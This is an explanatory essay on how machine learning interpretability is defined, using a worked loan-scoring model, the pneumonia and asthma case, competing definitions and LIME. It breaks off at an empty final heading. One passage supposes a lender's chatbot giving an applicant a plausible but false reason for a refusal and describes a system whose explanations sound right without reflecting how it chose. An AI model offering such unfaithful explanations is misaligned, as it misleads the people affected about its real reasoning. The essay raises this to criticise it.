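# Definitions of interpretability in machine learning and the role of the audience's background

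## Why people ask for explanations of machine learning models

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case into an output. For example, it might estimate the chance of repayment from a loan application, or the risk of death from a patient's record. Programmers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases as well as possible. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models, and the people who run them or are affected by the results often want to know why a model produced a particular output. In the most common usage, a model is interpretable if someone can explain it in terms a human understands.

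A model's features are the facts that go into it. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.

### A loan model with three features

Suppose a lender wants to estimate which applicants will repay. Its model uses three features: annual income in thousands, the debt ratio (here, the share of the applicant's available credit already in use) and the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past. The model first combines these into a score, z:

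z = 1 + 0.05 × income − 4 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

It then converts the score into an estimated chance of repayment:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The conversion turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives 50%, and the lender grants the loan at 50% or more.

An applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments. The score starts at 1. Income adds 0.05 × 40 = 2, the debt ratio subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the missed payments subtract 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which leaves z = −0.6. Since e^0.6 is about 1.82, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1.82), or about 35%, and the lender refuses.

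The lender is fictional, but its model is a logistic regression, a common type that real lenders also use. *Logistic regression*, part of Google's public machine learning course, describes the same two steps. FICO, the American company behind the best-known credit scores, trains logistic regression credit models on features that include a debt ratio and the number of late payments. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

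With one missed payment instead of two, the applicant's score would be 0.2 and the chance 55%, enough for the loan. One missed payment lowers the score by as much as 16,000 of extra income raises it. Training set the 0.8 weight on missed payments based on how past borrowers behaved, but the formula doesn't show who those borrowers were or why missed payments went with default among them.

### From a short formula to a neural network

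A neural network contains many sums like the one for z, arranged in layers. Each sum is a neuron, and the neurons between the features and the output form the hidden layers. The number of parameters grows quickly as neurons are added. In Google's *Neural networks*, a page from the same course, adding one hidden layer of four neurons to a model with three inputs raises the number of parameters from 4 to 21. The four neurons each need three weights and a starting value, which makes 16 parameters, and the output needs five more.

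Extra layers alone add nothing, because a sum of sums is still a sum. Designers therefore put each neuron's result through a further step, often one that replaces negative results with zero, and this step makes the weights hard to read. Suppose one neuron in a bigger loan model computes 2 × missed payments − 0.1 × income, with negative results replaced by zero. For an applicant with an income of 40, the neuron's result is zero whether there are two missed payments or none. For an applicant with an income of 20, two missed payments raise it to 2. A missed payment no longer has a single, fixed effect, and three other neurons with their own weights feed into the same output.

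Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody chose them individually. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training but not the particular behaviour that emerges. Developers can look at every weight and still be unable to explain why the network produced a given output.

Even very small models can be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks. One of them has 432 weights and finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its sixteen hidden neurons do (one holds the largest number seen up to the previous step). They used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99%. The other eleven neurons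 are mostly more complicated, and ARC does not regard the trained network as understood. The largest one it thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

ARC requires an explanation to let someone calculate a network's accuracy from the weights alone, without running it on examples, which is a hard standard to meet. The researchers met it for a network of ten weights that finds the smaller of two numbers, deriving an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to what they measured. Many people would accept less, and a rough account of five neurons may well be useful. But even with a network of only a few hundred weights, someone can know every weight without knowing why those weights work.

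In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the same gap in a full-size model. The share of randomly generated maths problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves is easy to measure by testing it, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano calls the model a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic", but thinks an explanation very likely exists. One partial method, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), by researchers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, splits a language model's weights into simple components, only a small fraction of which matter for any one input. The paper presents this method as a basis for further analysis, much of which is still to be done.

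### What accuracy leaves out

People would have less need for explanations if a good test score were enough reason to trust a model. Developers usually test a model by holding back some past cases during training and then comparing its outputs with what actually happened. A lender whose model passes might reasonably say that it does not care how the model works. Lipton partly agrees, arguing that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without being interpretable.

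Accuracy on test data covers only part of what people care about. Lipton argues that the demand for interpretability arises from a mismatch between the formal objective of training, which is to predict well on data like the past data, and the real consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to pick productive people and also to be ethical and lawful, but developers usually cannot optimise directly for ethics or legality.

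A mismatch can also arise because people react to the model. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Suppose the refused applicant owes 5,000 against limits of 10,000 and persuades the card companies to raise the limits to 20,000. The debt ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the score rises from −0.6 to 0.4, and the estimated chance of repayment goes from 35% to 60%. The lender now grants the loan, although the applicant is no better able to repay it. Testing the model on old records would not reveal this loophole if few of those borrowers had used it. Someone who saw the weight of −4 on the debt ratio and knew how credit limits work could spot it quickly.

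### The asthma patients

The best-known case of a model that scored well but could have done serious harm comes from medicine. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.) The project also tried a less accurate method that produced written rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

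The rule accurately described the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to admissions, because a hospital that followed it would send asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive. A test on held-back records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because asthmatics tended to survive in those records too.

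The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as dropping asthma from the features, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home as well. The researchers therefore used logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight, which they could set to zero or change from negative to positive.

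This was a real sacrifice of accuracy, and Lipton warns against making one merely to satisfy an institution's bias against new methods. The pneumonia team had a better reason, and later evidence supports them. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a newer kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these patterns too. The newer model was also slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843), so seeing the problem did not require giving up accuracy on this dataset.

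Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is used for. In slides from a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, presumably because an insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Incomplete problems

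Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe this difficulty more broadly in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that it omits something important that developers therefore cannot train or test the model for. The pneumonia researchers could not list in advance every group of patients whose good survival rate depended on special care, and no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Sometimes the objective is only a proxy for the real goal. For example, a clinical system may optimize for lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment.

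Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it. The refused applicant's 35% chance of repaying is also a measure of uncertainty. If the estimate is sound, about 35 of every 100 such applicants would repay, and a lender can weigh that against the interest it would earn. No comparable number exists for whether the refusal was fair. Doshi-Velez and Kim use a "fair" loan classifier as one of their examples of incompleteness, since fairness may be too abstract to write fully into the system. Even a developer who builds in protection for particular groups may overlook a bias that nobody anticipated.

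This goes somewhat further than Lipton's mismatch. Developers can sometimes fix a mismatch by writing a better objective, as Lipton acknowledges, but they have to know what to put in it. When they don't, an explanation can help a person notice that something is missing, but it will not supply the missing part.

Some systems therefore need no explanation, such as Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of those that serve advertisements, sort mail by postal code and keep aircraft from colliding. An explanation is unnecessary when a bad output has no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance can meet only the second condition, since a failure may kill people. The loan model meets neither, because a refusal matters a good deal to the applicant and testing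 against repayment records cannot show that the lender's decisions are fair.

### Who has to understand

All of these arguments rely on somebody who knows enough to see that something in an explanation is wrong. The asthma rule alarmed people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A skilled programmer without that knowledge might have accepted it. A doctor would probably have noticed the problem in a written rule but could easily have missed it in a column of weights. Caruana and colleagues draw a graph even for a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, partly because some users are less comfortable with numbers, and they want the model to be intelligible to its users "whatever their background".

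People also want to understand different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a clinician may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model that confirms familiar facts, while a hospital ethicist may care more narrowly about whether the decisions are ethical. The refused applicant wants to know why their application failed. An official looking for discrimination needs to see the pattern across thousands of applications, and the developer needs to know which weight to change. The common definition requires that a human understand the model, and any of these people would count as that human.

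## The common definition and its rivals

The common definition comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who define interpretability in machine learning as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They took the wording from Merriam-Webster's definition of "interpret" and, apart from the machine learning setting, added only "to a human". Anyone who applies the definition to a real model still has to decide what to explain, in what terms, to whom, and who judges whether the explanation has worked.

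### What the definition leaves open

In the definition, the verbs "explain" and "present" have no object. Broniatowski (2021) adds "output" in brackets as the object when quoting the definition in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other writers choose the model's internal workings. For the loan model, the output is the 35% chance of repayment, and the internal workings are the formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish global interpretability, which is knowing a model's general patterns, from local interpretability, which is knowing the reasons for one decision. Telling an applicant that one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval explains that refusal well, but it tells an official very little about how the model treats thousands of other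 people.

"Understandable terms" could mean the features themselves, categories that mean something to an expert, or prototypes, which are typical examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention the last two, and give "neurological disorder" as a category for a group of diseases. A lender could therefore explain the refusal by giving the debt ratio, by calling the applicant overstretched, or by pointing to similar borrowers who defaulted, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one of these.

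The word "human" in the definition can mean anyone. Later in the paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that decision-makers, scientists, safety engineers and machine learning researchers bring different background knowledge, and that a bedside decision allows far less time than a scientific study. They offer these points as hypotheses for later research and include neither knowledge nor time in the definition. NIST faced the same problem in 2020, when it published draft principles for explainable AI. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) quotes Jonathon Phillips, an engineer who co-wrote the draft, as saying that an explanation that satisfies an engineer "might not work for someone with a different background".

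The definition also doesn't specify who decides whether an explanation has succeeded. Doshi-Velez and Kim found that some researchers at the time showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as a list of rules, and then searched for the best model of that type. They write that both approaches rely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly finds that most work on explainable AI used only the researchers' intuition of what a good explanation is. Those researchers know how models work, so in practice "a human" has probably often meant someone with a machine learning background.

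### Rival definitions

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) restates three other influential definitions. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Biran and Cotton (2017) call a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations. Miller defines interpretability as how well an observer can understand the cause of a system's decision.

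Barbiero and colleagues regard Miller's definition as close to that of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, but a person can predict a decision without understanding its cause, and vice versa. A broker who has seen hundreds of the lender's decisions may predict nearly all of them without knowing which features the model uses. The refused applicant may understand that the second missed payment caused the refusal but be unable to predict the decision for a neighbour with a different income and different debts.

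Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. It is interpretable if it describes a system's internals simply enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary meaningful to the user. It is more complete if it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They expect the two to conflict, since the most accurate explanations are hard to read and the most readable ones often give people little help in predicting what the system will do. Later papers sometimes confuse this definition with the common one. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) credits Gilpin and colleagues with a definition worded almost exactly like Doshi-Velez and Kim's from 2017.

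Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, are more interested in what a model can teach people about its subject. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and they judge the result by three criteria:

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. A good average is not enough if the errors fall mostly on one group, or if the model changes a great deal when trained on slightly less data.
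- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. This is the same thing as faithfulness.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about. In genomics, for example, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of one model.

The pneumonia research shows why all three are needed. The neural networks had the best predictive accuracy. A printout of their weights would have had perfect descriptive accuracy but given a doctor no insight. The rule about asthma patients came from a less accurate model, yet it described that model correctly and was highly relevant to anyone deciding whom to admit. Murdoch and colleagues accept that the criteria can conflict, and weigh them according to the purpose. Someone checking a model for unfairness, for instance,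 may care more about descriptive accuracy than about the last percentage point of predictive accuracy.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also start from a dictionary definition. In the Cambridge dictionary, an explanation is the details or reasons that make something clear or easy to understand. They point out that which details are useful, and whether those details make anything clear, depends on the audience, so their definition of explainability begins with "given a certain audience". Because understanding is hard to measure objectively, they then weaken the definition somewhat by counting any means of simplifying a model or its outputs as an approach to explainability. A developer could therefore cut a network from a million parameters to ten thousand and report progress without showing that any applicant understood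 it better.

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for models that are themselves understandable to people. In the definition that Broniatowski quotes from Rudin, a model counts as interpretable if constraints on its form make it useful to someone or keep it consistent with "structural knowledge of the domain". Monotonicity is one such constraint. In the loan model, it means that an extra missed payment can only lower the estimated chance of repayment, which an engineer can confirm from the sign of one weight without consulting anybody. A model can therefore count as interpretable because it obeys domain knowledge, even if nobody outside the lender understands it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) goes further and treats interpretability as mainly a feature of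 the model's form, independent of the data and of anyone's domain knowledge. It still describes interpretability as an ability to understand, but doesn't specify who should have that ability.

Standards bodies have also defined these terms. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, defines interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of the purpose its designers gave it. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour", and it has a separate clause on the expertise of that audience.

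| Definition | Object of the explanation | Terms | Audience | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Not stated | "Understandable" | A human | Not stated |
| Kim, Khanna and Koyejo | A method's results | Not stated | A user | A comparison of the user's predictions with the results |
| Biran and Cotton | A system's operations | Not stated | A human | Not stated |
| Miller | The cause of a decision | Not stated | An observer | Not stated |
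| Gilpin and colleagues | A system's internals | Simple descriptions in the user's vocabulary | The user | Not stated |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Relationships in data | Charts, language or equations, depending on the audience | A particular audience | The audience, for relevancy |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A model's functioning | Details or reasons | A given audience | The audience |
| Rudin | The model itself | A constrained form | "Someone", or nobody in particular | Usefulness, or agreement with domain knowledge |
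| NIST | The meaning of an output | The system's purpose | The user | Not stated |
| ISO/IEC | Reasons for a system's behaviour | Not stated | A given human audience | Not stated |

Only Kim, Khanna and Koyejo include a test that an outsider could run. Murdoch and colleagues, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and ISO/IEC all replace "a human" with a particular audience. This is an improvement because a lender using their wording has to name an audience before claiming that its model is interpretable. But the lender could still choose its own engineers as the audience.

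### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

Many writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Those who separate them sometimes do so in opposite ways.

Broniatowski illustrates the difference between explanation and interpretation with a car's "check engine" light. An explanation is that the car's programming detected irregular fuel flow. The driver's interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. Explanation describes the mechanism and mainly helps technical staff, while interpretation is what the output means for someone who has to act on it. NIST's framework follows this usage, in which explainability concerns "how" a system made a decision and interpretability concerns "why".

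Rudin uses the terms in nearly the opposite way. For Rudin, an interpretable model is one whose own form people can follow. An explainable model, in the wording Broniatowski quotes, is a black box (a model whose workings people cannot follow) that someone has built a second model to explain. The formula for the loan applicant's score, which NIST counts as an explanation, is therefore what makes the model interpretable for Rudin. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues similarly call interpretability a passive characteristic that comes from a model's design, and explainability an active one that covers anything done to clarify how the model works.

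Gilpin and colleagues also disagree with Rudin about how explainability relates to interpretability. They hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that not every interpretable model is explainable, because an explainable model must also be complete enough to answer questions and be audited. In Rudin's terms, people build an explanation for a black box because it is not interpretable.

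In practice, people seem to use the term more as Rudin does than as NIST does. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia, ten of whom took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. The sample is too small to establish how the whole field uses the term, but it does suggest that a lender's engineers and a compliance officer who follows NIST could agree that a model is "interpretable" and mean quite different things.

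Definitions of "transparency" vary as well. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. In the March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification, a system is transparent when the relevant people receive appropriate information about it, such as its limitations, data sources and design choices. A network with billions of weights could be transparent in the second sense but not the first if a company published all of that information about it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* makes interpretability one part of transparency.

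ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term so that organisations can work out how to comply with a regulation whichever word the regulation contains. This is sensible for a standard, but readers still cannot tell from it what a particular regulator or company meant by the word.

### Four test cases

Suppose a company answers a request for an explanation by printing out all of its model's weights. For the loan model, this would be four numbers, and an applicant with a calculator could use them. ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations on each image, according to Gilpin and colleagues. Reading out the parameters at one per second would take about 19 months without a break, and doing the operations for one image by hand at the same rate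 would take more than 300 years.

Gilpin and colleagues regard a disclosure of all of a model's weights and operations as a perfectly complete explanation that is not interpretable. It also fails Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition, because a user could predict the output from it only in principle, not efficiently. The common definition excludes it only if the weights are not "understandable terms", which is not obvious, since each weight is an ordinary number and each operation is mostly multiplication and addition. The ISO/IEC draft addresses the case directly with a note that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

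A correct explanation of a thousand pages, written in plain language, is harder to classify. It seems to meet the common definition, since each sentence is in understandable terms. Gilpin and colleagues would reject it if it is not simple enough for a person to understand, but a judge with expert help and several months may understand it when a doctor with five minutes cannot. Lipton considers a stricter standard, in which a person must be able to work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time, but concedes that "reasonable" is subjective and that the limits of human brainpower still leave a range of several orders of magnitude.

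A document's total length may also matter less than the length of the part someone needs. A decision tree is a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer. A full tree with ten levels of questions has 1,024 endings, which would fill over a thousand pages at one ending per page. An applicant answers only ten questions and reads one ending. The same document is therefore a short local explanation for the applicant and an exhausting global one for the official looking for discrimination.

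The most serious problem with the common definition is that it does not explicitly require an explanation to be true. The lender's chatbot could tell the refused applicant that they have not lived at their address for long enough, and the applicant would understand this at once, even if the model does not use length of residence. Doshi-Velez and Kim presumably take truth for granted, because they want explanations so that people can check whether a system's reasoning is sound. Murdoch and colleagues rule out the chatbot's answer by requiring descriptive accuracy, and the prediction test of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo would expose it as soon as the applicant tried to predict decisions from length of residence. NIST's draft principles of 2020 likewise listed the accuracy of an explanation separately from whether users find it meaningful.

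An explanation can be false even if nobody intends to deceive. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions and another explains the strategy in words. The second model learns to reproduce explanations that human players gave, so its output may sound plausible without describing how the first model chose. Gilpin and colleagues consider it fundamentally unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

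The ISO/IEC draft allows an explanation to express either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part in it. A lender could therefore explain a refusal by giving a good reason that the model never used. An applicant who wants a different outcome next time needs to know the rationale.

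The last case is a human expert, such as a loan officer who refuses an application and gives clear reasons. People often regard such experts as interpretable. Lipton points out that the reasons are unlikely to reveal how the officer's brain reached the decision, and that people may decide by one process and explain by another. For example, university admissions staff have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality", but journalists and social scientists whom Lipton cites say these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

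The loan officer easily satisfies the common definition. Under a definition that requires understanding of internal workings, such as the one most of the 15 interviewees gave, no human expert is interpretable. Lipton accepts that explanations like the officer's can be useful even if they reveal nothing about mechanism, much as a student learns more from a supervisor's reasons than from a one-word answer. Still, it would be odd to accept an unverified account from a model merely because people accept such accounts from each other, since a developer can change one feature and rerun the model to see whether the stated reason makes a difference. Nobody can properly run this test on a loan officer, because the officer would remember the first application.

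### Whether the definition is circular

The common definition is not strictly circular, because Doshi-Velez and Kim leave "understandable" undefined instead of defining it as "interpretable". But it may seem to say only that a model is interpretable if someone can interpret it, since "interpret" already means "explain in understandable terms". Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". The glossary of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues comes closer to being circular. They define comprehensibility as the ability to represent learned knowledge in a way humans can understand, and trace the idea to the computer scientist Michalski, who wanted the parts of a description to be "directly interpretable in natural language".

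The common definition of interpretability may be correct, but it is uninformative because it comes with no test. By contrast, defining "soluble" as "able to dissolve" is useful because anyone can put a substance in water and see whether it dissolves. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo supply a test for interpretability by replacing understanding with successful prediction. Barbiero and colleagues build on this idea, calling a model interpretable to a user if the two reach the same results from the same inputs, once someone has translated between the model's terms and the user's. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) instead counts a model as interpretable only if it satisfies every constraint in a set written by industry experts.

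Both approaches avoid the circularity, but each has a drawback. The broker who predicts the lender's decisions without knowing any of the reasons would pass a prediction test. Constraints written by insurance specialists may ensure that those specialists can follow a pricing model, but not that a customer can understand why a premium has gone up.

### Lipton's objection: one word for several ideas

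Lipton observed in 2016 that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. This could mean that everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down, or that the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific" character. After surveying the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas.

Whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on the definition. A linear model adds up weighted features, as the loan model does to get its score. If interpretability means understanding the training procedure, linear models are more interpretable, because mathematicians can prove that training one leads to a unique solution. If it means grasping the whole model at once, a linear model with thousands of features may be less interpretable than a compact network. If it means that every part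 has an intuitive meaning, a linear model doesn't qualify when its developers have heavily processed its features, which they often must do to match a network's accuracy.

Even a weight on a plain feature can mislead. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. This is plausibly because people in those groups are more likely to get vaccinated and more vulnerable to flu. Someone without domain knowledge could read the weight correctly and still draw a dangerous conclusion.

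Doshi-Velez and Kim are less worried. They think the existing notions of interpretability seem reasonable to people because they are reasonable, but agree that these notions cannot settle harder comparisons, such as between a model with few features and one with few prototypes. More precise definitions have not ended the disagreement. A decade after Lipton's paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question, and Barbiero and colleagues quote Murphy's claim, in a 2023 textbook, that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist.

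People can still call a model interpretable, but Lipton recommends that they give a specific definition and then show that the model meets it. For example, a lender could report that loan officers correctly predicted the model's decision in 90 of 100 new cases, and anyone could dispute that claim. A lender that only advertises its model as "interpretable" has not answered Lipton's objection.

### Krishnan's objection: the aims without the explanation

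Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) shares the complaint that the term lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and also questions whether people need interpretability as much as they suppose. They usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination, and there may be other ways to get those. For example, a lender can check for discrimination against women by comparing the refusal rates of women and men with similar repayment records, without examining the model's weights.

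In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote applies a similar approach to medicine, arguing that a model's opacity is a problem only insofar as it threatens efforts to ensure that the model works beyond its training data or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Explanation methods are one possible remedy. Another is reliabilism, the view that good evidence that a model is reliable can justify trusting it, whether or not people understand it.

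This is persuasive when people know what they want and can measure it, but weaker when they do not know what to look for. In the pneumonia research, a readable rule, rather than a test on the old records, exposed the asthma pattern. Someone could have found it by studying the records directly, but they would have had to think of asthma first.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only "one of" the ways to make such gaps visible, so they can accept that Krishnan is right about many cases. Krishnan's argument is also weaker for the refused applicant. A statistical audit may show that the lender's decisions are accurate and fair on average, but the applicant will not learn from it that one fewer missed payment would have been enough to get the loan.

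## Explanation as translation into the reader's vocabulary

The common definition of interpretability requires "understandable terms", but the terms a model computes with are seldom the ones its readers think in. The loan model uses weights and decimals, while the refused applicant thinks about wages, bills and two late payments. Explaining the model to the applicant is therefore a kind of translation, from the model's computation into concepts the applicant already has.

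A translation can lose part of the original or distort it. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, whose debt ratio is 0.5, that they are "overstretched". This loses information, because the word fits a ratio of 0.9 just as well. "You owe too much" would be worse, because the model's input is the share of available credit in use, not the amount owed. The model rates the applicant's 5,000 of debt against limits of 10,000 less favorably than somebody else's 50,000 against 200,000, so the applicant would come away with a false belief about who gets loans.

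The comparison with translation is imperfect because a bilingual reader can check a translation against what the novelist meant, but nobody meant anything by the 0.8 weight on missed payments. A large network may also distinguish things for which people have no word. However, a developer can test an explanation by rerunning the model on as many altered applications as they like, which is a better check than most translators have.

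Even an exact translation can be misunderstood. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, points to a gap between what an explainer wants to convey and what the listener understands. For example, a lender might correctly say "credit utilisation" to an applicant who thinks it means how often they use their card.

### Faithfulness and readability

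An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. Its readability is how easily a given reader understands it, whether or not it is faithful. The chatbot's explanation that a refusal was due to length of residence was readable but not faithful.

Most explanations fall somewhere in between. Take 27 imaginary applicants, one for each combination of three incomes (20, 40 and 60), three debt ratios (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) and zero, one or two missed payments. The loan model grants 17 of them a loan and refuses 10. Here is how three explanations of its decisions compare:

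| Explanation | Applicants for whom it gives the model's decision | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses anyone with two missed payments. | 20 of 27 | Count missed payments |
| Start with one point. Add one for every 20 of income. Take away one for every quarter of available credit in use and one for every missed payment. The lender grants the loan at zero points or more. | 27 of 27 | Add and subtract small whole numbers |
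| The full formula | 27 of 27, with the exact chance of repayment | Multiply decimals and use an exponential |

The one-line rule is easier to read than the formula but less faithful. It is wrong about seven applicants. One of them has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 0.25 and two missed payments, and the model gives this person an 80% chance of repaying.

The points system is much easier than the formula and makes no mistakes on these 27 people. It rounds the weight on missed payments from 0.8 to 1, which only matters for applicants with more extreme values. For example, the model would narrowly approve an applicant with an income of 100, a debt ratio of 0.25 and six missed payments, but the points system would give them minus one point. So a well-chosen explanation can be more readable without being much less faithful. I don't expect this to be so easy in general, because the loan model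 has only three features and its weights happen to be close to round numbers.

*Leveraging Mental Models* describes both ways of failing.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) looked at explanations of why a system had identified reviews as fake. Explanations faithful to the model could seem opaque or arbitrary to users, while friendlier ones could be only weakly related to what the model did.

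### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an influential method for automating this kind of translation. LIME produces a post hoc explanation of a single output, and it works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

LIME first converts the input into units a person recognises. A text classifier may represent words as long lists of numbers, but LIME's explanation refers only to whether each word is present. For an image, the units are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes thousands of altered copies of the input by randomly removing words or greying out patches, and records the model's output for each. It fits a simple model to these results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The reader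 sees a feature attribution, which is a short list of words or patches showing how much each raised or lowered the output.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as a formula:

explanation = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, g is a candidate simple model, and π measures how close each altered copy is to the case. L measures unfaithfulness by adding up the squared differences between the outputs of f and g for all the copies, each weighted by its closeness. Ω measures complexity, such as the number of features with a nonzero weight. Adding a feature is worthwhile only if it reduces L by more than it increases Ω. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues simply set a maximum number of features, K.

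A straight-line explanation fitted near one case may not hold for others. Near the refused applicant, whose chance of repayment is 35%, the best straight-line fit to the loan model lowers the chance by about 18 percentage points per missed payment. Near an applicant with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 0.25 and no missed payments, whose chance is 95%, the fit lowers it by only about 4 points. Both figures are correct, because the curve that turns scores into chances is steep in the middle and flat near the ends. A reader who assumed the first figure applied to everyone would greatly overestimate the effect of a missed payment on the second applicant's chance.

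LIME can expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. Anyone who knows what Christianity and atheism are can see that such words are a bad basis for telling them apart, even without knowing how the classifier works.

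Ribeiro and colleagues also recognised that readers differ. They suggested that machine learning practitioners may be able to interpret small Bayesian networks (diagrams of how some facts make others more or less probable), while lay people may prefer a few weighted features. K could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant and left other values to later work. The formula limits how much the reader must take in, but the developer still has to guess which units the reader will recognise.

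A poor choice of units can make a correct explanation impossible. In an example from the paper, a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of image patches can explain this label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A linear approximation can also fail if the model's behaviour is too irregular even near the case being explained, although LIME can estimate how well the approximation matches the model there and report this to the user.

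### How reliable LIME proved to be

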